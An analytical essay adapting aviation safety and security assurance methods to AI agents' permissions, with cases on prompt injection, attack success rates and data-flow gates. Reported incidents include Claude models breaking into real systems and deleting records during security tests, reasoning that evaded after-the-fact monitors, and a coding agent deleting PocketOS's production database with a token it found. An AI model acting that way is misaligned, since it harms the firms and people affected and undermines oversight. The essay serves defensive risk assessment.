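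Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule as the best practical advice available. His earlier rule, the "lethal trifecta," covered only data theft, while Meta's also covers harmful changes. But he objected that Meta's diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe," because an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to every sensitive system, so an agent without it can't change anything that matters much. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk."

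The rule has a larger gap for hazard assessment because it addresses prompt injection, and Meta says it isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes. If the purchasing agent read only trusted messages from employees, it would comply with the rule but could still tell Northern Packaging what a rival charges. The rule also doesn't account for severity, so it applies equally to an agent that can pay $5 and one that can pay $5,000.

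A firm can instead forbid particular pairs of permissions. The example company in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) doesn't let an agent read its database and also send external email or make web requests. If an agent would otherwise receive both, a filter removes the communication permission. This rule would prevent both of the purchasing agent's disclosures, but the agent could no longer write to suppliers.

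*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a less drastic method. A program outside the model records what the agent has done and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. An agent could therefore hold both permissions but not use both in the same session. To test this without depending on the model's judgment, Muruaga inserted the harmful tool calls directly. The success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

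Muruaga also proves that the program blocks every forbidden combination, but only if the list of combinations is complete and the program checks requests one at a time. The program keeps a separate history for each session, so it could miss a combination spread across two sessions, such as the purchasing agent saving a price to a file on Monday and emailing the file on Tuesday.

### How aviation handles combined failures

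An aviation engineer could fairly reply that certification has never relied on assessing functions separately. The FAA has manufacturers look for failure conditions in the whole airplane as well as in each system and piece of equipment, and its guidance covers integrated systems and common causes separately. For example, the general safety rule exempts single brake failures because another rule already limits how much they can lengthen a landing. But if a broken hydraulic line in the brakes also affects the ground spoilers, wing panels that help an airliner stop, the exemption doesn't apply, and the manufacturer must analyze the combined effect.

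The purchasing agent's hazard table was based only on the function-by-function step. The equivalent of an airplane-level assessment would start with outcomes the firm must avoid, such as disclosing suppliers' confidential data, losing more money than it can afford, or entering into an unauthorized contract. The assessor would then ask which permissions could together produce each outcome. STPA also begins this way, so the two methods differ less here than their supporters sometimes suggest.

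The reply is right about the method, but before copying the missing step, the firm must restrict the connections between the agent's tools. An airliner's designers decide how its systems connect, so engineers can analyze a fixed set of connections. The seat-back entertainment system, for example, can't start sending data to the autopilot during a flight. An agent's model can pass anything it has read to any tool it can call, and it chooses the sequence of calls as it works.

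### Grading the whole agent or its data flows

One way to account for combinations of tools is to assign a level to the whole set of permissions. OpenAI suggests a suitable measure, the "maximum completed effect," which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. An agent that can both read the supplier database and email anyone could disclose all 2,000 suppliers' details before any such decision, so its set of permissions is hazardous.

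This accounts for the danger but, like Stanford's tiers for whole agents, loses much of the benefit of grading. Database lookups would need level B evidence instead of level D.

Grading data flows is more precise. A flow runs from a source, such as the database, to an outlet, such as email. The purchasing agent might have these:

| Flow | Worst outcome | Class | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's record to the same supplier | It reveals the firm's own notes about that supplier | Minor | Allow |
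| A supplier's record to another supplier | It reveals confidential prices or bank details | Major | Refuse unless an employee approves |
| Many suppliers' records to any outsider | It reveals thousands of prices and account numbers | Hazardous | Always refuse |
| An account number in an email to the bank | The firm pays a stranger | Major | Pay only the registered account |

The payment gate already enforces the last rule. A second gate could enforce the others by recording which suppliers' records the agent has opened in the current session. If the agent has opened only one supplier's record, the gate would let it email that supplier, and it would block all other emails. The gate wouldn't need to analyze the text of the emails, so it could be almost as simple as the payment gate. It would need level B because it must stop a hazardous flow. With this gate, reading the database could stay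 rated minor and email could stay rated major.

Analyzing flows also solves most of the counting problem. An agent with 20 sources and 10 outlets has 200 flows, no matter how many steps the data passes through, as long as the data keeps its label. Grouping tools by capability reduces the work further. Wang and colleagues covered all 211,575 pairs with ten forbidden combinations, three of which were redundant.

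The main drawback for the firm is that the agent becomes less useful. An agent that compares quotes from three suppliers couldn't then write to the cheapest one without an employee's approval or a new session. The employee would have to notice that a phrase such as "we have a better offer" reveals something about another supplier's quote. Rules based only on broad capabilities would also block a lot of harmless work, since about four in five of the combinations that Wang and colleagues flagged weren't real risks.

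Flow rules work best for narrow agents. A shell can copy, rename or encode data, so the firm would have to give all the shell's output the strictest label on any of its inputs. A browser signed in to several accounts has the same problem. For agents like these, the firm may have to grade the whole set of permissions instead.

Even for a narrow agent, flow rules cover only harms that depend on where data goes. They wouldn't stop the agent from renewing the document-signing subscription, because a payment to an approved vendor is a permitted flow. To prevent that, the firm has to list unauthorized contracts among the losses and then require approval for any payment that doesn't match an existing order.

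## Attackers and models that misuse their permissions

Aviation's assurance levels deal with parts that break and developers who make mistakes. The fifth premise is that agents fail for the same reasons. But an agent can also fail because someone wants it to, such as a fraudster who plants instructions in an invoice. Models can also misuse their access without an attacker, as several did when they broke into real organizations' systems during security tests.

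### How aviation handles deliberate interference

Safety analysis under section 25.1309 leaves out sabotage, and regulators no longer think that rule is enough for connected aircraft. The FAA's proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) calls the agency's existing regulations "inadequate and inappropriate" for the weaknesses that come with more connections between systems. The FAA has attached special conditions on security to every new large airplane project since the Boeing 787. The proposal would make these conditions a general rule, but it still wasn't final in June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). EASA adopted its own version in 2020.

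These rules cover "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction," which includes hacking and malware but not physical attacks or jamming. The main industry documents each have a US and a European number. DO-326A (ED-202A) describes the process for assessing security risks, and DO-356A (ED-203A) describes the methods. EUROCAE replaced ED-202A with *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), though EASA's guidance still refers to the older version.

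Aviation's security process uses the severity classes from its safety process. A manufacturer determines how an attack could affect the aircraft, assigns that effect to one of the five classes, and looks up the corresponding security assurance level, from 0 to 3. The table follows Torens's *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*.

| Severity class | Software level | Minimum security assurance level |
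|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 3, plus a second measure at 2 |
| Hazardous | B | 3 |
| Major | C | 2 |
| Minor | D | 1 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 |

The security level expresses confidence that a protective measure, such as a filter between two networks, will resist attack. Software developed to DO-178C level A doesn't automatically earn a security level, because DO-178C contains no guidance on cybersecurity. But some of the same development work can count toward both levels.

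The top row is stricter than the rule for sharing development levels, under which a single part at level A is enough for a catastrophic condition. For security, a manufacturer needs two measures that are independent, diverse and isolated from each other. A firm that followed the security rule couldn't rely on a single gate, however good, to protect a shell with production credentials.

Security engineers rate how hard an attack would be, rather than estimating a probability as safety engineers do. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) defines risk as the combination of severity and the potential for attack. Lomas (2025), in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, lists three factors in the rating: whether the attacker needs inside knowledge, whether the attack works at any time or only in certain phases of flight, and how much skill and special equipment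 it takes. The resulting protection score ranges from 0 (none) to 30 (very high).

An instruction planted in an invoice would score badly on all three. Anyone can send an invoice on any day, and writing the instruction takes no special equipment. Most of the protection would have to come from controls between the agent and the bank.

### Why a chosen input has no failure rate

An agent's failure rate rises when fraudsters send more forgeries, as in the earlier example of forged invoices. Fraudsters can also discard the versions that fail, which makes each forgery they send more likely to work. Last year's failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of next year's.

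Multiplying probabilities also becomes unsafe. The cargo fire calculation multiplied the probability of a fire by the 1 in 1,000 chance that the detector was broken. This works because an accidental fire is no more likely to start when the detector is broken. An arsonist who knew about the broken detector would pick that flight, and the factor of 1,000 would disappear. Similarly, an accidental overspend is unlikely to happen while a payment gate has silently failed, but a fraudster who can tell that the gate is down will act immediately.

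### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers have made their models much harder to hijack. In the system card, or published test report, for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behavior, succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the version of the model for approved organizations, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for injections hidden in content the model reads.

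Choosing a robust model helps. Four of the low-cost models that Yao and colleagues tested carried out an injected deletion in about half of their runs. But even 0.41% is about four times aviation's limit for a minor failure, although the two aren't really comparable because the 0.41% is a share of attacks and aviation's limit is a rate per hour of normal operation.

The number of attempts matters as well. Digital Applied gives 200 attempts per scenario for the coding test. If an attacker had a 0.41% chance of success per attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be:

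1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

At 2.09% per attempt, it would be more than 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more dangerous, but a model that resists one version of an attack may also resist many similar ones.

Some evidence suggests that attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. VentureBeat describes a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attackers could continue over several turns. These were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules, so the figures don't apply directly to planted text. Of the three developers that VentureBeat compared in early 2026, only one had published how its results changed between 1 attempt and 200. A firm that sees a single percentage in a system card should find out how many attempts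 the attacker had.

### The least protected route

An attacker wants a particular result, such as a copy of the supplier records, and will use any tool that can produce it, whereas a careless agent misuses whichever tool it happens to be using.

Suppose the purchasing agent leaks confidential records by mistake through email once in 10,000 sessions, and through some other tool once in a million. A gate on email would prevent 99% of the accidental leaks. It might prevent none of the deliberate ones, because an attacker who finds email blocked can turn to the other tool. For accidents, the risks of the separate routes roughly add up, so a rarely used route contributes little. For attacks, what matters is the easiest route:

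Difficulty of causing a harm = lowest difficulty of any route to that harm

Barriers along a single route still help, since the attacker has to defeat all of them. Strengthening one route does nothing for the others.

This can undermine grades that look reasonable individually. Suppose the firm has built its level B gate on outgoing email and then adds a tool for tracking deliveries. The agent enters a parcel number, and the carrier's server returns the parcel's location. The likely error is a wrong number, so an assessor rates the tool minor and asks for level D evidence. But if the field accepts any text, the agent could enter a supplier's bank details and so send them to whoever runs the server. The bank details would then have only level D protection, however good the email gate was.

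Lomas explains that aviation security engineers following ED-203A look for such detours by calculating every possible pivot through each part of the system. ED-203A requires this analysis only for systems whose failure would be at least major, but Lomas cautions that the others may still be worth examining. The FAA proposal would make manufacturers consider systems both separately and in relation to each other, because a threat can spread from one to the next.

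The firm should therefore start with each serious harm, list every permission that could lead to it, and either close each route or give the permission the level that the harm requires. Closing the route usually costs the firm less. For example, if a gate accepts only parcel numbers that already appear in the firm's delivery records, the tracking tool can keep its level D. The rules on data flows close routes to disclosure in the same way. A gap in the list is much more serious under attack, because an overlooked route that might cause one accident in ten years might also be the first one that an attacker uses.

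Attackers who don't know the firm's systems may never find the weakest route, and aviation's ratings give credit for secrets that an attacker would have to learn. The firm shouldn't count on much of this credit, because the host gives the model a description of every tool. An attacker who can influence the model may not need to know the tools in advance.

### Severity at the worst possible moment

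The purchasing agent's hazard table lists uncapped payments as hazardous rather than catastrophic, partly because somebody would probably notice within an hour or two. That assumption is reasonable for a fault that is equally likely to appear at any time, but a fraudster would choose a Friday evening. By Monday morning, the agent could pay out more than $60 million if the account held that much, so the permission would be catastrophic for many firms.

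The gate's daily cap of $20,000 would limit the loss over the same weekend to about $60,000, which is still major. The firm can lower a class because of limits that work at any hour, but it should be wary of lowering one on the grounds that an employee would probably notice the problem.

The tracking tool shows the other half of the adjustment, because a likely mistake with it is minor but its worst use is hazardous. An assessor who considers only mistakes will miss the hazardous use. For each permission exposed to outside text, the assessor needs to ask what someone who wanted to hurt the firm could do with it.

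### Models that exceed their task

Neither of aviation's two processes clearly covers a model that misuses a permission the firm has given it. The safety process covers faults and mistakes, while the FAA's definition of unauthorized interaction refers to "human action."

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines cases in which four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access on. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

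| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts, but stopped when it realized they were real |
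| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed everything was simulated. After a longer investigation of the first three, it concluded that they also involved misalignment, meaning that the models' behavior departed from what their developers intended. It found both recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish the task) and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

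Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Anthropic showed the outputs of its tool calls one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. Researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's output mentioned possible harm more often, but the model was about as likely to continue as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

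A written instruction can lose its effect as an agent works. When researchers inserted a reminder to interact only with the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. A purchasing agent's instruction never to pay an unregistered account could weaken in a similar way during a long job, so the firm can't rely on it to block such payments.

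The second concerns monitors, several of which Anthropic tested on the three main incidents. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the classifiers used in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because its reasoning led them to the same wrong conclusion, that the systems were simulated.

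The models had been told to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, so this doesn't show that a purchasing agent is likely to start breaking into other companies. The misconfiguration may be the more practical lesson, because the hazard assessment rated a shell in a sealed sandbox as minor, and these sandboxes were supposed to be sealed too. A firm that relies on a sandbox should test every day, from inside it, that nothing outside is reachable.

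An agent's internet access can be deliberate, as it was in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

### How far outside evidence supports trusting the model

Newer models behave better in these tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always correctly stated first that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the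 improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. If awareness explains much of it, a firm's own trials could also make its agent look safer than it is.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for the evaluation organization METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of their training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect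 a higher risk.

METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although the published version has no redactions. The review concerns catastrophic harm, so it doesn't show how often a model might overstep in a purchasing department. But it gives companies little reason to lower a permission's level just because the model using it seems well behaved. If the model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, a more capable one could be less safe.

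### Which half of the method survives

Supporters of the aviation method have a good reply to much of this. Severity classes describe effects, so they apply whether the cause is a bug, a fraudster or a reckless model. Aviation's security process uses the same classes as its safety process. The firm can likewise use the same hazard table, but it needs to consider worse uses and worse timing when filling it in.

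The reply doesn't justify the probability limits. Aviation security engineers replaced them with ratings of how difficult an attack would be, which are judgments and can't be checked by counting failures. EASA also sets no single threshold for acceptable risk. For example, the same potentially major effect might be unacceptable for a large airplane but acceptable for a large helicopter.

Difficulty ratings work poorly when the model is the source of the misuse. A model with a payment tool already has the inside knowledge, access and skill that an outside attacker would need to acquire. For any action within the model's permissions, those factors would add almost nothing to the protection score, and only barriers outside the model would raise it.

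Testing also changes, because security testers assume that the system is insecure and try to prove it, which is called refutation. Lomas recommends giving them the source code, the design documents and access to the designers. The firm can do all of this for its payment gate, but not for a model that it only buys access to.

Levels A and B of the illustrative requirements change little, because they already depend on conventional code. Level C needs revision, because its trials and test attacks can't establish a limit on what a determined fraudster will achieve. If outsiders can write to the agent, as suppliers can, a major permission should also have a limit in code. The gate would then have to check the payee for even a single payment, however well the agent had done in testing.

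## Changes after approval and responsibility for the level

The sixth premise is that a permission's grade stays accurate in use, or that somebody revises it when it doesn't. Aviation has detailed rules for this, but they didn't prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing set the class of one function early in development, then made it much more powerful without changing the class.

### The 737 MAX function that kept its class

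The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose automatically by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS was originally designed to move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing assessed this design in late 2012, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash of October 2018. Pilots in a simulator dealt with unintended stabilizer movement of that size, and Boeing classified the failure as major.

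In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, because flight tests had shown that MCAS needed to do more at those speeds. The stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two activations that the pilots didn't correct would move it to the end of its travel.

Boeing did review the class after this change. It reasoned that failures were more serious at high speed and that the limit there had hardly changed, so the failure was still major. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of how Boeing checked the low-speed case. It reports in one passage that pilots experienced the full movement in a simulator and rated it as minor, and in another that Boeing never simulated more than 0.6 degrees.

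Boeing's assessment had other gaps. Its engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, but judged this no worse than a single activation because they expected pilots to correct each one. The simulator tests also moved the stabilizer directly instead of reproducing a fault that could cause the movement, so the pilots in those tests didn't face the other alarms such a fault would set off.

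Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the higher limit but didn't update the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that Boeing also never updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

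### What the class decided

Because the failure was rated only major, Boeing didn't have to do the detailed analyses that hazardous and catastrophic failures require. It could also let MCAS rely on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

KNKT made a rough calculation to show how much the class mattered. About 250 aircraft had flown about 2,000 hours each, and each had two sensors, so there was one failure in a million sensor-hours. That rate, 10⁻⁶ per hour, meets the limit for a major condition (10⁻⁵) but not for a hazardous one (10⁻⁷).

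One failure is very little evidence for a rate. Boeing's longer record for all 737s includes 25 false stall warnings in 240 million flight hours, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is right at the hazardous limit. But if Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have required a different design, however reliable the sensor was.

Boeing did rate the failure as hazardous in one set of less common flight conditions. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ there, it multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this isn't the industry's standard approach and that the 1 in 1,000 figure comes from guidance for selecting flight tests.

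### Assumptions about pilots

The class also depended on what pilots would do. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions that Boeing based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would easily recognize an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls.
- This wouldn't take exceptional skill or strength.
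- They would immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

Boeing allowed about four seconds for a response, one to recognize the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only slightly more than one degree in that time.

On the Lion Air flight, a misaligned sensor gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. This activated MCAS, but it also set off a continuous stall warning and airspeed and altitude alerts. The captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds, as Boeing had assumed, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds before he used the switches to move it back. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew didn't fully correct the last few activations. All 189 people on board died. A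 similar sequence killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March.

The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew landed safely, but it took them 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to work out that they should switch off the stabilizer's motor. Neither Lion Air crew knew about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

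The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's assumed response times. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the problem. A test pilot who knows which failure is coming is also a poor guide to how an airline pilot will react on an ordinary flight. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA and called for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots.

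The purchasing agent's hazard table contains a similar assumption, that an employee will notice a run of bad payments within an hour or two. The firm should record that assumption next to the class and test it, ideally while the employee is handling other problems the same fault would cause.

A modest change to a limit can also have the same effect as the change to MCAS. If the firm raised its daily cap in the same proportion, from $20,000 to about $83,000, a one-day loss would still be rated major. But the agent could lose about $250,000 over a weekend, which would be rated hazardous.

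### The PocketOS deletion

MCAS changed because Boeing decided to change it. An agent's authority can also grow because of a file that everyone has forgotten.

In April 2026, the coding assistant Cursor, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers relied on. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates it to April 24.

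The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't work, it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would let it and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the production volume was gone nine seconds later.

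The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the incident shows that the written rules didn't prevent the deletion.

Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs on two details. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but its setup process didn't make the choice clear, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. These limits mostly restrict where a token works. Apart from a system for outside apps, Abdelwahab doesn't describe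 any token that could change domains but not delete data.

They also disagree about backups. Crane found that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, which left him with a copy three months old. Abdelwahab responds that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere and that it recovered all the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, but this was probably the situation before the recovery, since Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the data was restored.

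An assessor could have graded this agent in several ways. The table applies the illustrative severity scale to each.

| What the assessor grades | Worst outcome | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The task, a repair in staging | The company loses test data | Minor |
| The token's purpose, changing domains | Customers can't reach the service until somebody restores the domain | Major |
| The token's real authority | The company loses its live data and the backups it can reach | Hazardous or catastrophic |
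| The same authority after Railway's fix | The company can cancel the deletion for 48 hours | Major, if somebody notices in time |

The third row was correct at the time, although neither the agent's task nor the token's stated purpose indicated it. Railway's eventual recovery of the data doesn't lower the class, because more than 30 hours after the deletion the company still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. An assessor should rely only on a recovery method that the firm has tested.

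A class can also fall without any change to the agent, as in the last row. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

Other deletions happened because the agent's environment wasn't what people thought it was. In the misconfigured security tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent deleted files after its user told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the feature meant to enforce such limits.

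### Which changes invalidate a level

A change can affect the severity class, the evidence behind the level, or both. The table shows what the purchasing firm would have to reconsider after five kinds of change.

| Change | Example | Could the class change? | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model | Usually not, because the class already assumes the worst use of the permission | All trials of the agent |
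| New credentials | An employee saves an administrator's key where the shell can read it | Yes | Tests of what the shell can reach |
| Changed tool definition | The payment tool begins to accept foreign currencies | Yes | Tests of the gate, and trials that use the new option |
| New data | The supplier database now includes scans of passports | Yes | Rules on where the data may go |
| New users | Suppliers can write to the agent directly | Yes | Trials and test attacks |

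New model versions are probably the most frequent of these changes, but they affect a well-designed grade the least. At levels A and B, the evidence mainly concerns conventional code, which stays the same when the model changes. At levels C and D, the firm has to repeat its trials.

New credentials are more dangerous because they can raise the class without anyone making a decision about the agent. For example, one misplaced key could raise the purchasing agent's shell from minor to catastrophic.

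The currency example shows how a small change to a tool can make a gate ineffective. A gate that checks only that the amount is no more than 5,000 would allow a payment of 5,000 British pounds, which is worth more than $5,000. The gate's code would still pass all its original tests.

### When aviation requires requalification

Aviation's most explicit rules on this subject are in DO-330, the standard for certification software. Zietsman, drawing on an account by Pothon and colleagues, describes three cases, which the table applies to the purchasing agent.

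| What has changed | What DO-330 requires | Payment gate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No requalification | The same code runs in the same place | The weights, instructions, tools and settings are all the same |
| Only the surroundings | The applicant must show that they are equivalent and that the software's operating requirements still apply | The firm moves the gate to another server | The firm starts buying from suppliers abroad |
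| The software itself | An impact analysis, then requalification of whatever the change affects | The firm rewrites the daily cap, so it repeats the tests of the cap | The provider releases a new version, so the firm repeats every trial |

In the first case, the version, operating environment, requirements, qualification level and development records must all be identical. In the second case, the earlier approval lapses unless the applicant can show that it still applies.

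Whether a change requires requalification depends on whether it affects the connection between the software's output and the certification objectives that rely on it, not on the size of the change. A new color scheme for the gate's log would not affect that connection, but replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in the cap might.

An impact analysis works for the gate because an engineer can trace which tests depend on a rewritten rule. Nobody can do this for new model weights. A provider might intend only to improve the model's coding, but the firm couldn't infer that the model still handled invoices the same way.

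Zietsman proposes applying the same idea to the documents that govern an agent, such as its standing instructions. Each document would state which events end its validity, how long it stays valid if none of them occurs, and who must renew it. An agent that relies on a collection of documents might need a new review once a set share of them had changed. At present, such instructions normally stay in force until somebody happens to replace them.

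The proposal is part of PromptQ, a framework that Zietsman developed and promotes. His finding that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a structural quality threshold comes from a companion study, so it is not independent evidence that the framework improves safety. He also acknowledges that the comparison with DO-330 is an analogy, since that standard covers certification software, not instructions in ordinary language.

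An expiry date would still be useful and is easy to add, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent had current instructions and broke them. The authority needs to expire as well as the document. For example, the firm could issue bank credentials to the gate for 90 days at a time and renew them only after a review. If everyone forgot the review, the agent could no longer make payments.

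Zietsman describes the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance how a medical algorithm may change and what results would require a new submission. The purchasing firm could similarly decide in advance that a new model version may replace the old one if it passes the same trials and test attacks, but that any new tool or credential requires a fresh hazard assessment.

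### What software could reassess

Software can detect many of these changes. When the firm approves a tool, the host could store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's name, description and schema that changes if any of that text does. If the fingerprint later differed, the host would suspend the tool. It could do the same for the model's version number and the agent's instructions and settings.

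This wouldn't detect a server that changes what a tool does without changing the tool's description. To catch that, the firm could regularly test the tool's behavior, for example by making a payment to a dummy account.

A program could also search every file the agent can read for keys and tokens. It would then have to look up each token's permissions with the service that issued it, because the token at PocketOS had far more authority than its purpose suggested. If the service couldn't provide them, the safe assumption would be that the token allows everything the account can do.

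Software can also repeat the trials. At ten seconds each, 300,000 simulated payments would take one copy of the agent about 35 days, but 100 copies could finish in a little over eight hours. The firm could test a new model overnight, although each test would cost about $30,000. It couldn't test free-form emails this way, because people would have to judge them.

The severity class is much harder to automate. A program can detect that the supplier database has a new column, but somebody has to decide how much harm disclosing it would do. A language model could suggest an answer, but models often assign different severities when a tool's description is vague.

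The MCAS case also shows that detecting a change is not always enough. Boeing knew that the limit had risen to 2.5 degrees, reviewed the class and kept it. An automatic alert would not have given its engineers new information or changed their assumption about pilots.

For these reasons, automation is better suited to withdrawing authority than to renewing a grade. If the gate detected a change, it could stop accepting payments from the agent until someone completed the review. The agent could meanwhile keep preparing payments for an employee to make, so a false alarm would waste some time but not stop the firm from paying its suppliers.

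### Who assigns the level

In aviation, the manufacturer applying for approval classifies failures and produces the evidence, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. The FAA also delegates some of its work to people who work for the manufacturer but act on the FAA's behalf.

This arrangement worked badly for the 737 MAX. Boeing's delegated organization had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA at first kept control of the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It didn't object to delegation, which is common around the world, as long as the regulator has enough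 staff and information to supervise it.

An agent's permissions usually have no regulator at all, and several companies share the applicant's role. At PocketOS there were four.

| Role | Company | What it controlled | What it was poorly placed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | The model's training | Which credentials and data the agent could reach |
| Host maker | Cursor | The agent's standing instructions and its checks on commands | What the token allowed |
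| Service provider | Railway | What each token and command could do | Why the agent wanted to delete the volume |
| Deployer | PocketOS | The project's own rules and where it stored the token | That a token for domains could delete data |

Each company had part of the information needed to see the danger. Railway received a valid request that looked the same as one from an ordinary deployment script. PocketOS knew the data was vital but, according to Crane, had no warning about the token. The FAA had a similar problem with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had given information about the system in fragments to separate groups, which made its implications hard to recognize.

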